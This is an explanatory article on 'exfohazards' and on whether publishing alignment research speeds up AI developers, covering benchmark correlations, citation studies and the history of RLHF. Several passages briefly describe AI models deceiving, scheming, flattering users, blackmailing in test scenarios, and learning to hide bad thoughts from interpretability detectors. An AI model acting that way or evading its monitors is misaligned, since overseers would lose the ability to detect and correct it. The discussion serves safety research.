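# Exfohazards: when publishing alignment research helps AI developers

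## What is an exfohazard, and where does the word come from?

An exfohazard is true information that is harmless or even useful to the person who learns it, but does harm once it spreads. People use the word mostly when discussing artificial intelligence (AI), especially for AI safety research that could also help companies build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. The word dates from July 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI.

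Yudkowsky contrasted a plot spoiler with the DNA sequence of smallpox. Someone halfway through a novel might pay a penny to avoid hearing the ending, and forum users who hide it behind a spoiler tag do so for the reader's sake. Yudkowsky did not expect that reading the smallpox sequence would hurt him, but he would prefer that nobody could find it. He also imagined a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials. A person who learned the recipe might profit by using or selling it, but everyone would be better off if nobody knew it than if everybody did.

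Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the one who acts a negative externality, and Yudkowsky used that term for the harm he had in mind. A little algebra makes the condition exact. Suppose that each person who learns a fact gains $g$ from it and, by using it, causes a total loss $L$ that falls evenly on a population of $N$ people. The learner bears only $L/N$ of the loss, so learning the fact pays for the individual when $g > L/N$. The population as a whole comes out behind when $L > g$. Both are true when

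$$\frac{L}{N} < g < L,$$

which is a wide range if $N$ is large. For a spoiler, $g$ is itself negative and nobody else loses anything. The model is crude (with a nuclear recipe the loss comes from a few users, not the average one), but it shows why nobody can expect people to avoid exfohazards in the way they avoid spoilers. Each of them has a reason to want the information.

### Bostrom's broader term

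Both of Yudkowsky's examples already had a name. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition doesn't specify who is harmed, so Bostrom's typology includes both the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen (a "data hazard") and the "spoiler hazard". He illustrated the latter with his own father, who used to avoid the news so that he could watch a recorded football match in suspense, but Bostrom's grandfather would drop hints about the result.

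Information can be hazardous even if it does more good than harm. A job applicant suffers from an information hazard if a rival knows more and gets the job. A criminal also suffers from one, from his own point of view, if the police might learn where he is. Bostrom wanted to catalogue the ways true information can cause harm, and he left aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

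A term that broad is easy to misread. *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 explainer from Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, says that some people mistakenly take "information hazard" to mean only information that harms its knower. That is one subset of Bostrom's category, and the most worrying cases mostly fall outside it. Fiction probably contributed to the confusion. In the SCP Foundation, a large collaborative horror project, and in similar stories, texts and images harm whoever perceives them. One person who replied to Yudkowsky knew the word "infohazard" mainly from fiction, and another guessed that most modern uses of it go back to the SCP Foundation. Yudkowsky worried that the word had picked up mystical overtones from its use for information that harms the knower, and that people were then applying it to much more mundane dangers. He wanted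 to keep "infohazard" for information that would make the hearer say "Don't tell me that", and to find another word for the rest.

Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had already drawn this distinction in a 2020 lecture, separating "direct information hazards" from "external information hazards", which let somebody cause harm more generally. *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, a 2025 script by Liu and Writer for the YouTube channel Rational Animations, treats "exfohazard" as another name for Sandberg's external hazards. It also describes a case that led to deaths. In the 1990s someone anonymously posted a simpler method of making fentanyl online, illegal laboratories adopted it, and the drug became far easier to produce in quantity.

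Yudkowsky first raised the matter on Facebook, where the names he liked best were "malinfo" and "sociohazard". His forum post favored "sociohazard". Then a forum user called shminux suggested "outfohazard", a pun that treats the "in" of "info" as a direction, and Yudkowsky edited the post to say that he preferred it. In a second edit, he reported that his mind kept changing the word to "exfohazard", "so I guess that's what the word should be."

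Some readers instead proposed leaving "infohazard" to Bostrom and to people in biodefence, who use it for collective dangers, and calling the personal sort a "cognitohazard", a word borrowed from the SCP Foundation. One reply was that scholars might conceivably change their vocabulary but novelists would not, so newcomers would keep arriving with the meaning used in fiction.

Usage never became consistent. One reader who reviewed the post long afterwards had never heard anybody say "exfohazard", while another used it all the time. *Information Hazards*, the LessWrong page that indexes posts on the subject, still defined the older term broadly when an editor last revised the page in February 2024. Of the posts it lists from after Yudkowsky's, seven have some form of "infohazard" in the title and three have some form of "exfohazard", including one with both. One of the seven is the internal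 policy that Conjecture, an AI company, published two weeks after the new word appeared. People reading about AI will therefore often see "infohazard" where the writer means "exfohazard".

### Why the word took hold in AI

None of the examples in Yudkowsky's post is about AI. The word came to be used mainly in AI because of a peculiarity of the field, and explaining it requires defining a few terms.

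Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A system's capabilities are what it can do, such as writing software or planning a long project, whatever its aims. Capabilities research is work on extending them. AI developers are the organisations that train the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do both kinds of research, often on the same models.

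Many alignment researchers believe that a sufficiently capable unaligned AI system could be catastrophic, even to the point of human extinction. If they are right, alignment has to be solved before capabilities reach the dangerous level, and this order matters more than how fast either kind of work proceeds. A discovery that advances both may then leave the world worse off, even though it counts as progress in alignment.

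A researcher might work out how a neural network stores and retrieves facts, hoping to catch a model that conceals its aims. The result helps the researcher and colleagues with the same purpose, but an engineer at an AI developer might read the same paper and see a cheaper way to train a stronger model. The feared harm comes entirely through other readers, unlike that of a spoiler, which falls on the person who learns it.

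The smallpox comparison is also imperfect. To do harm with the viral sequence, a person has to want an epidemic or be very careless, whereas the engineer is doing an ordinary job and may think the work beneficial. Few people need the smallpox sequence, but somebody produced the alignment result hoping it would reduce the danger, and withholding it gives up some of the safety benefit its author hoped for.

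### From single results to nearly everything

In its narrow sense, the word applies to individual results, and researchers use it when deciding whether to post one. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* is an example of this deliberation. It expresses doubt that researchers can honestly quantify the good and harm their own publications will do, and warns that one careful person's analysis is no evidence that a result is safe to release.

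In December 2022, five months after the word was coined, *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (Ruthenis, 2022) extended it beyond research results to a correct understanding of why AI is dangerous. Thane Ruthenis defined an exfohazard as information that leads to bad outcomes if a large fraction of society knows it. "Hyperexistential" refers to outcomes worse than extinction, such as suffering on an astronomical scale.

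The argument starts from the assumption that researchers have found a reliable way to make an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking) pursue a chosen goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The method would therefore work for any goal, good or bad, and whoever held it would decide the future.

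Ruthenis thought nobody was likely to create a hell by accident, because specifying a hell takes about as much information as specifying a perfect world. Tools too crude to specify a perfect world would also be too crude to specify a hell, and a failure with them would kill everyone instead. Once the tools are good enough, the outcome depends on who chooses, and Ruthenis didn't trust governments, the general public or the rich to choose well. People who understood that alignment amounts to control would ask whose preferences the AI should serve, and some would choose their own.

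Ruthenis thought the public could still hear that ever more capable AI will end badly, without the detailed reasons, and that this ought to be enough to win regulation. Selected leaders of AI laboratories could hear the full account. Ruthenis would have left the final decision to a small group of philosophically minded altruists, probably drawn from the forum's own community, and admitted to feeling like a supervillain for saying so.

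Readers challenged that point. One replied that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would not abuse power, until they get it. Another held that the aim should be to prevent any single moment of total control, whoever would hold it. Ruthenis answered that the struggle to win and keep power corrupts people, rather than power itself, and that a group that had power only once, for as long as it takes to write some code, would escape that struggle. This is a guess about how people would behave in a situation nobody has been in, and most of the case for secrecy depends on it. A further, technical objection was that systems trained on human writing might turn out roughly aligned by default and be hard to point at arbitrary goals, in which case the account Ruthenis feared would be wrong. Ruthenis replied that even the post that introduced this hope gave it a chance of about 10% at best.

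Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the alignment group Orthogonal, used the word very broadly. *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024) called basically all ideas, insights and research about AI "potentially exfohazardous", because far more people and money go into capabilities than into alignment. Leake argued that even the concept of AI could qualify in some settings, because it is sometimes better for people to think about AI less often, however familiar they are with it. Bostrom's term for this is an "attention hazard", in which merely pointing to a known idea raises the risk. Leake was unsure but inclined to think that news of AI's power does more harm by leading some people to build it than good by frightening others.

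A reader asked where this would stop, and whether Alan Turing or Charles Babbage should have published. The question shows a weakness in using the term so widely, because a label that fits every idea in a field doesn't help people choose between them. Convergence Analysis had anticipated this problem in biology. Its explainer advised against calling all biological research an information hazard, and suggested "potential information hazard" where nobody can point to a specific reason to expect harm. Leake's "potentially" respects that distinction, though the word is easy to miss.

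### Objections to the word

Several people saw no need for a new term because English already has "secret", "confidential" and "dangerous information". Yudkowsky had himself argued, in an earlier forum exchange, that "secret" is the right word when one party doesn't want another to know something because the other would gain and the first would lose. But he thought the rarer case, in which a group's shared knowledge harms that same group, deserved its own technical term. An exfohazard in AI is supposed to be this rarer kind. If a developer uses a published insight to build a system that nobody can control, the developer's own staff are among the victims.

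One participant suggested "trade secret" as a translation for outsiders. Many people, this participant had noticed, find talk of exfohazards preposterous because it sounds like a boast of being clever enough to discover something dangerous, whereas engineers and officials readily accept trade secrets. Another participant felt that this came close to manipulating people, and the first replied that the term conveyed an accurate picture in language listeners could follow. The picture is incomplete, because a trade secret protects a firm's lead over its competitors, and a company that withholds a result for profit can use the same term as one that withholds it out of fear for everybody.

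The more serious complaint is that a short, technical-sounding word for information that people ought to suppress helps anyone with something to hide. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post imagined an organisation declaring its own blunders an infohazard, and a church saying the same of a priest's past abuse of children, because the truth would distress the congregation. Bostrom's definition makes this easy, since it requires only that the information might harm somebody. Speakers can use the word in its popular sense, for information that everyone agrees is dangerous, and if challenged, claim only that the information has some downsides. The commenter suggested interpreting "infohazard", when used without explanation, as "information that I want suppressed" and making the speaker give reasons.

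Another participant doubted that vocabulary was to blame. The church could make the same case with any word for communal harm, or with none. Accusing people of corruption because of a word they chose is also a poor way to refute them. It would be better to drop the label when discussing a concrete case and say who would be harmed and how.

"Exfohazard" does somewhat better than "infohazard" by that test, because anyone who uses the word is claiming that others will use the information and that the public will suffer for it. The organisation hiding its blunders would struggle to make that case, since the public generally gains from hearing about them. But the newer word is worse in another respect. People who warn of a spoiler usually want the same protection for themselves, while people who call something an exfohazard have normally learned it already and intend to keep using it. One critic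 called this hypocrisy, and argued that people who really believed in the danger would avoid learning exfohazards too, or else risk presenting a private monopoly as concern for others. That demand is too strong for alignment research, since nobody can align a system without learning how such systems work. The suspicion behind it is still reasonable, because the person who judges a result too dangerous for others usually gets to keep it.

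## How can an alignment result help AI developers, and can the help be measured?

Whether an alignment result is an exfohazard depends partly on how it could help people at an AI developer. It could help them in at least six ways, some of which would leave much clearer evidence than others.

### What a developer can gain

The simplest case is a finding that improves a model directly. Neural networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. A full explanation of superposition would help alignment researchers read a model's internal states. It might also show engineers how to design a network that does the same work with far less computation, which they could use immediately. This example was hypothetical when alignment researchers discussed it in early 2023, and they knew of no attempt to make a network more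 interpretable that had also made it more capable.

Some safety goals are partly capabilities, so progress on them helps developers automatically. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by being more accurate, by being better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), or by being more honest about what it believes. Greater accuracy is a capability gain, so they advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. They had a similar worry about training models on users' preferences, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does, because users prefer smarter models.

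A paper can also motivate someone else's invention. By early 2023, two capabilities papers had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, a mechanism that language models use to continue repeated patterns, as a core motivation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later case, in which findings about how models represent information inspired a new way of fine-tuning them (adapting a trained model with further training). The person who does the extra work gets the benefit, perhaps years later. This makes it hard to determine how much credit the original paper deserves, because people forget where they got an idea and also cite papers that didn't influence them.

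Other research provides a tool for building better models rather than an idea for one. An engineer who wants a model to learn a new skill normally trains it, tests it, guesses what went wrong and tries again. If a tool can show whether the network has learned the relevant concept, each round takes less time. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for this reason that interpretability tools will speed up development and may worsen races between companies. Influence functions, one such tool, estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model. Orgad and colleagues describe a robotics project that used them to remove bad demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data.

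Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to make this kind of tool central to training. Its *Intentional design* proposes predicting what a model would learn from a given piece of data and then intervening to change what it learns. The company's first demonstration, discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop*, targets hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent. A small detector reads the model's internal states, and its output is used both to steer the model while it runs and as a reward in further training. Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath acknowledged on the podcast that such techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. If the techniques do work on those models, developers will get a safer model and a better product from the same research.

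Sometimes a result helps developers just by showing that something is possible. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb could be built, and that knowledge was valuable even without the design. A safety team that tests a model for dangerous abilities may reveal that an ability is within reach and worth paying for. Scores on dangerous tasks also tend to rise with general ability, so a competitor may learn from them that it has fallen behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. The team gives away more if it publishes its methods. To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators look for prompts and fine-tuning data that bring out abilities its developer hadn't noticed, and these work equally well for someone who wants the abilities.

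Developers can also save money by learning which ideas work. Most advances in AI have come from broad hunches and trial and error, and trials on large models are expensive, so a careful comparison of methods is useful even if none of them is new. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods. The result was sobering for interpretability researchers, but it can help an engineer who wants a more controllable product decide which methods to skip.

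The last kind of help is commercial. Even a very capable model is hard to sell if it ignores instructions or invents facts. In *The case for stopping AI safety research*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that much applied alignment work amounts to making models usable, which lets companies keep scaling them up. Another replied that progress comes from scale, and that safety research contributes neither better hardware nor more efficient algorithms. That is a fair description of the research, but developers pay for larger models with revenue and investment, and both depend on having something customers will use. How much this matters depends on what customers would have paid for a less reliable model, which nobody in the discussion estimated. One participant suspected that alignment work might instead slow capabilities progress, because a developer with an unreliable model might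 try to get more value out of it by making it more capable.

### Leaked tests

Publishing can also do harm without making any model more capable. A safety test samples a model's behaviour, and the evaluator hopes that the sample represents all the situations nobody has checked. If a developer trains the model on the test, the score goes up but the sample is no longer representative. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests but not on the road. An AI developer can train on a test by accident, since test questions posted online may end up in the text that models learn from. A weaker form of the problem occurs when a developer never trains on the test but discards every model that fails and tries again, which gradually selects for models that pass.

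In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately trained against public tests. They had AI agents propose training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving general capability. The researchers covered ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and Chen and colleagues report that the methods also generalized. Training against a test can therefore bring real improvement, but anyone who later wants to check the model independently will need different questions.

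Detectors that read a model's internal states have the same weakness. If training penalizes a model whenever a detector flags a bad thought, the model may learn to have the thought in a form the detector misses. Some people in AI safety call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", and *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong discussion, applies the objection to Goodfire. The company's broader plan is somewhat different. It would split each training update into meaningful components and choose which to apply. The discussion leaves open whether that avoids the problem.

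Evaluators can protect themselves by keeping some tests private, so they have a reason for secrecy even when they expect no capability gain. Published descriptions of how people test and monitor AI models may also reach future models, since no filter is likely to catch everything.

### The safety-capabilities ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to measure the side effects of their own work. Suppose a researcher starts with model A and tries to raise its score on a safety test. Models B and C both score higher than A, but B has about the same general ability as A, while C is more capable. B is clearly an improvement, but C is harder to judge because a more intelligent model may avoid more accidents and may also do more damage, whether by itself or through misuse. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's unintended gain in general ability a capabilities externality.

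They recommend that researchers first measure how much a method improves a safety metric, such as how well a model spots unusual inputs. Researchers should then check whether the method also improves something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or scores in Atari games. The aim is to improve what they loosely call the safety-capabilities ratio.

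Taken literally, a ratio would behave badly. The two scores have different units, and dividing by a capability change close to zero gives an enormous and meaningless number. Their example of anomaly detection suggests a better way to write the idea. Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones are also better at noticing anomalies. Let $f(C)$ be the safety score one would expect, from that trend, of a model with capability $C$. If a method moves a model from capability $C_0$ and safety score $S_0$ to $C_1$ and $S_1$, its gain beyond the trend is

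$$D = (S_1 - S_0) - \bigl(f(C_1) - f(C_0)\bigr).$$

If a method only makes the model more accurate, the model moves along the trend, so $D$ is zero even though the safety score has gone up. $D$ is positive when a method catches more anomalies at the same accuracy.

A method with a positive $D$ can still be harmful, because $C_1$ can be much larger than $C_0$. Such a method is acceptable to someone who thinks safety only has to keep pace with capability, but not to someone who fears that a certain level of capability is dangerous whatever the safety score. Hendrycks and Mazeika allowed for the second view by suggesting that more cautious researchers look for methods with almost no effect on capabilities.

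They also considered the objection that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the problems of advanced systems. They answered that plenty of important safety problems are already tractable, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to provide stronger models. Later data partly support them. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, used a language model to score 477 safety papers and posts, nearly all from 2019 to 2025, by how far their central result depended on frontier models. Just 13 (2.7%) needed something available only at the frontier, although the share was 7.3% among the most-cited quarter. Another 33% benefited from stronger models without strictly needing them. The scores describe research that people chose to do and publish, so they can't show what safety research would have looked like if capabilities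 had stalled.

The two measurements work best for methods that alter a model, because the side effect appears in that model. They miss most other kinds of help. A paper that explains a mechanism inside an existing network doesn't change any scores when it comes out, and neither does the news that something is possible. If an engineer uses the paper a year later to build a better model, the researcher's measurements won't include the gain.

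### Correlating safety benchmarks with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose coauthors include Hendrycks and Mazeika, examines safety benchmarks rather than methods. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress, which is possible whenever a safety score rises just because a model is more capable. The usual worry about exfohazards is the reverse, that safety research will advance capabilities, but both depend on how closely safety and capabilities are linked.

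The researchers first needed a single number for general capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results in a matrix $B$ with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate because of its units. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. Writing those weights as a vector $PC_1$, the capability score of model $i$ is

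$$\text{score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, a strong open model at the time, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next, Ren and colleagues ran safety benchmarks on the same models, scored so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and about zero if they are unrelated. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

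| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
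| GCG attacks | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Strongly negative correlations, unlike those near zero, indicate problems that got worse as models improved. Sycophancy is a more interesting example of this than weapons knowledge, because a model that knows more biology will almost by definition know more dangerous biology. Ren and colleagues noticed that scores on moral knowledge benchmarks rose with capability while scores on moral behaviour benchmarks did not, but they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring.

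Their treatment of calibration shows how much depends on the choice of metric. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what turned out to be true. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in an answer and $p_c$ the fraction of answers given with that confidence that are right. The score then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_c - c)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_c(1 - p_c)\bigr].$$

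The first part of the Brier score is miscalibration. The second gets smaller as $p_c$ approaches 1, so a model can improve its Brier score just by getting more answers right. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the square root of the miscalibration part alone had a correlation of 20.1%. A safety team that compared models by Brier score would mostly be comparing their accuracy.

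### What the correlations miss

These figures don't measure spillover. A high correlation shows that more capable models tend to score better on a safety benchmark, not that research aimed at the benchmark makes models more capable. Height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but teaching children vocabulary doesn't make them taller. Similarly, a method could stop models from repeating misconceptions without affecting anything else, even though TruthfulQA scores generally rise with capability. Ren and colleagues instead concluded from high correlations that larger models will probably solve the problem anyway and that safety researchers might do better to work on something else.

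A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a result is safe to publish either. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability in the data, but a company may be much more willing to launch a model that resists them. The analysis also left out transparency research because that area lacked established benchmarks, so it can't settle whether publishing interpretability work is dangerous.

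GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows a kind of help that the method cannot detect. Its creators hoped it would support experiments in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues found a 77.7% correlation with capability and classed it as a capability benchmark in practice. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) then used it as half of its measure of general capability. Safety research had given the whole field a new way to measure capability. The correlation shows that GPQA measures capability, but not whether having the benchmark helped developers make faster progress.

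Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about individual correlations. They tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability by combining GPQA with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks shrank to −0.16, although the data were too noisy to establish that the relationship had changed. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they had 18. The figures from 2024 therefore describe the models of that period and may not hold for later ones.

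Papers also differ on whether a given benchmark measures safety or capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how prone models are to unsafe behaviour when they act as agents, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measures capability with the LMArena leaderboard, where users vote for the answer they like better. Ren and colleagues had used an earlier version of the same leaderboard to measure alignment.

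A study of spillover would have to start from an intervention rather than a collection of finished models. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) proposes a question of this kind for future research: how often do methods that reduce hallucinations also increase the capabilities a model would need for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative? The paper has no data on this. An answer would be more informative than another correlation across models, but it still wouldn't show how publishing a method affects the field.

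### Following the citations

To learn about the effects of publishing, researchers have to find out who reads the papers, and citations are the most accessible evidence. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) used citations to study interpretability and analysis research, which tries to understand how language-processing systems work. Its citation network contained 185,384 papers: those from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, everything they cited, and everything that cited them. Most of the citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside that subfield.

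Mosbach and colleagues then examined 456 papers from outside interpretability that the subfield's ten most-cited works had strongly influenced, according to an automatic rating. Over a third of these papers proposed new methods, which the researchers regard as evidence against the common complaint that interpretability research never improves models. But some of the new methods reduce bias, so the share that made models more capable must be smaller. Among the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield, which mostly introduced popular models, datasets and methods, 28 showed no strong influence from interpretability. Orgad and colleagues, citing the same study two years later, stress that most citations don't credit interpretability with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. The two accounts are compatible, because most papers that cite this research use it as background and a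 minority build something with it.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) extends the counting to papers on the safety of language models. On average, these papers influenced work in more than four scientific fields, including some as distant as materials science. The study also counts GitHub stars, which users give to code they like. Stars may be slightly closer to practical use than citations are, but neither count measures whether a developer used the work to train a better model.

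Citations also can't show what would have happened without a paper. If a developer reached a capability level at time $T_1$ with the paper's help, and would have reached it at $T_0$ without it, then the paper sped the developer up by $T_0 - T_1$. Only $T_1$ is observable. A heavily cited paper may have saved no time because other groups were about to find the same thing. An engineer may also save months with a forum post and never cite it. Mosbach and colleagues' network has poor coverage of forum posts and company blogs, where much alignment research first appears.

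In a survey of 138 researchers and practitioners, most agreed that progress in language processing from 2019 to 2024 would have been possible but slower without interpretability and analysis research. Half gave improving models' capabilities as a reason why the work matters. However, 31% thought it wasn't important for engineering large language models, the area closest to what AI developers do. People who worked in the subfield rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. These are impressions, mostly from academics, and PhD students made up 41% of the sample. Only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did no research.

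## Did human-feedback training turn an alignment idea into a commercial breakthrough?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of alignment research that became commercially valuable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were worried about misaligned AI developed it for modern neural networks in 2017, and five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Several people involved have since explained their aims. They disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success and about whether somebody else would soon have done the same work.

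### How RLHF works

A newly trained language model predicts how a piece of text is likely to continue, which is different from doing what a user asks. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, often failed to follow instructions or made things up. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team tried to fix this. With the help of 40 contractors, the team turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

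The contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors compared answers that models had given to the same prompt. The team used these comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers to prompts. Finally, the language model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read the answers in this last step, so a modest number of human judgments can guide a lot of training.

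The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to people's choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a standard one from statistics. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The chance depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, it is $1/(1 + 0.37)$, or about 73%, and a gap of 2 points raises it to 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

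Training adjusts the reward model's scores to give higher probability to the choices people actually made. The penalty for each comparison is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a correction almost three times as strong. The 2017 version allowed for careless mistakes by assuming that people choose at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the predicted chance of picking A from 73% to about 71%.

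### One target for safety and sales

The procedure works the same way whatever people's reasons for preferring an answer. Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting it. They feared that AI systems would pursue objectives that don't match human values, and they thought reinforcement learning could be useful for many more tasks if people didn't have to write the goal as a formula, which is hard even for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

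InstructGPT served both alignment research and OpenAI's commercial interests. Most of its prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models, and almost half of them asked the model to generate text, such as a short story. Customers who want a document summarized and researchers who want AI to do what people intend both want a model that follows the instruction and doesn't invent anything. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented material in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it wasn't significantly less biased.

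RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. A researcher who had checked InstructGPT for gains in general capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, might have found nothing to worry about. But RLHF let ordinary customers use more of the ability the model already had. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the public tests didn't reflect how people used their models.

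### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, later defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), where he explains that he had wanted since 2015 to train AI systems on human judgments of their actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always tell whether an action is good and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He hoped to move on to stronger methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. But most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on human judgments was too expensive to be practical.

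In experiments from 2017, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and robot simulations, and chose the clip that better matched a short description of the task. The system learned most of the tasks from at most five hours of human time, without seeing the official score. It learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

Applying RLHF to language models took longer. A 2017 prototype wasn't promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, then led a team that worked on the problem and finished its first project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the group that used it on real requests and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the team.

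Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes another path to ChatGPT in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). He writes that by 2021, John Schulman's team at OpenAI was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Some alignment researchers joined because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. One researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", since it kept the question-and-answer format and RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. In a reply to Ngo, a member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled arguing at the time that the honesty argument for WebGPT was obviously bad.

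Other companies were doing similar work. At DeepMind, Irving started work on the company's first large language model in 2020 and then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later recalled that he hadn't expected the method to work, and that the company needed it to build a real chatbot. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, presented its first language assistant as a laboratory for alignment research and then trained one with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer.

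OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

### What InstructGPT's result measures

The most quoted result from InstructGPT is that people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ngo uses this result to argue against Christiano's claim that supervised training would have done nearly as well as RLHF. When he quotes OpenAI's sentence, he adds in brackets that the larger model had also received supervised fine-tuning.

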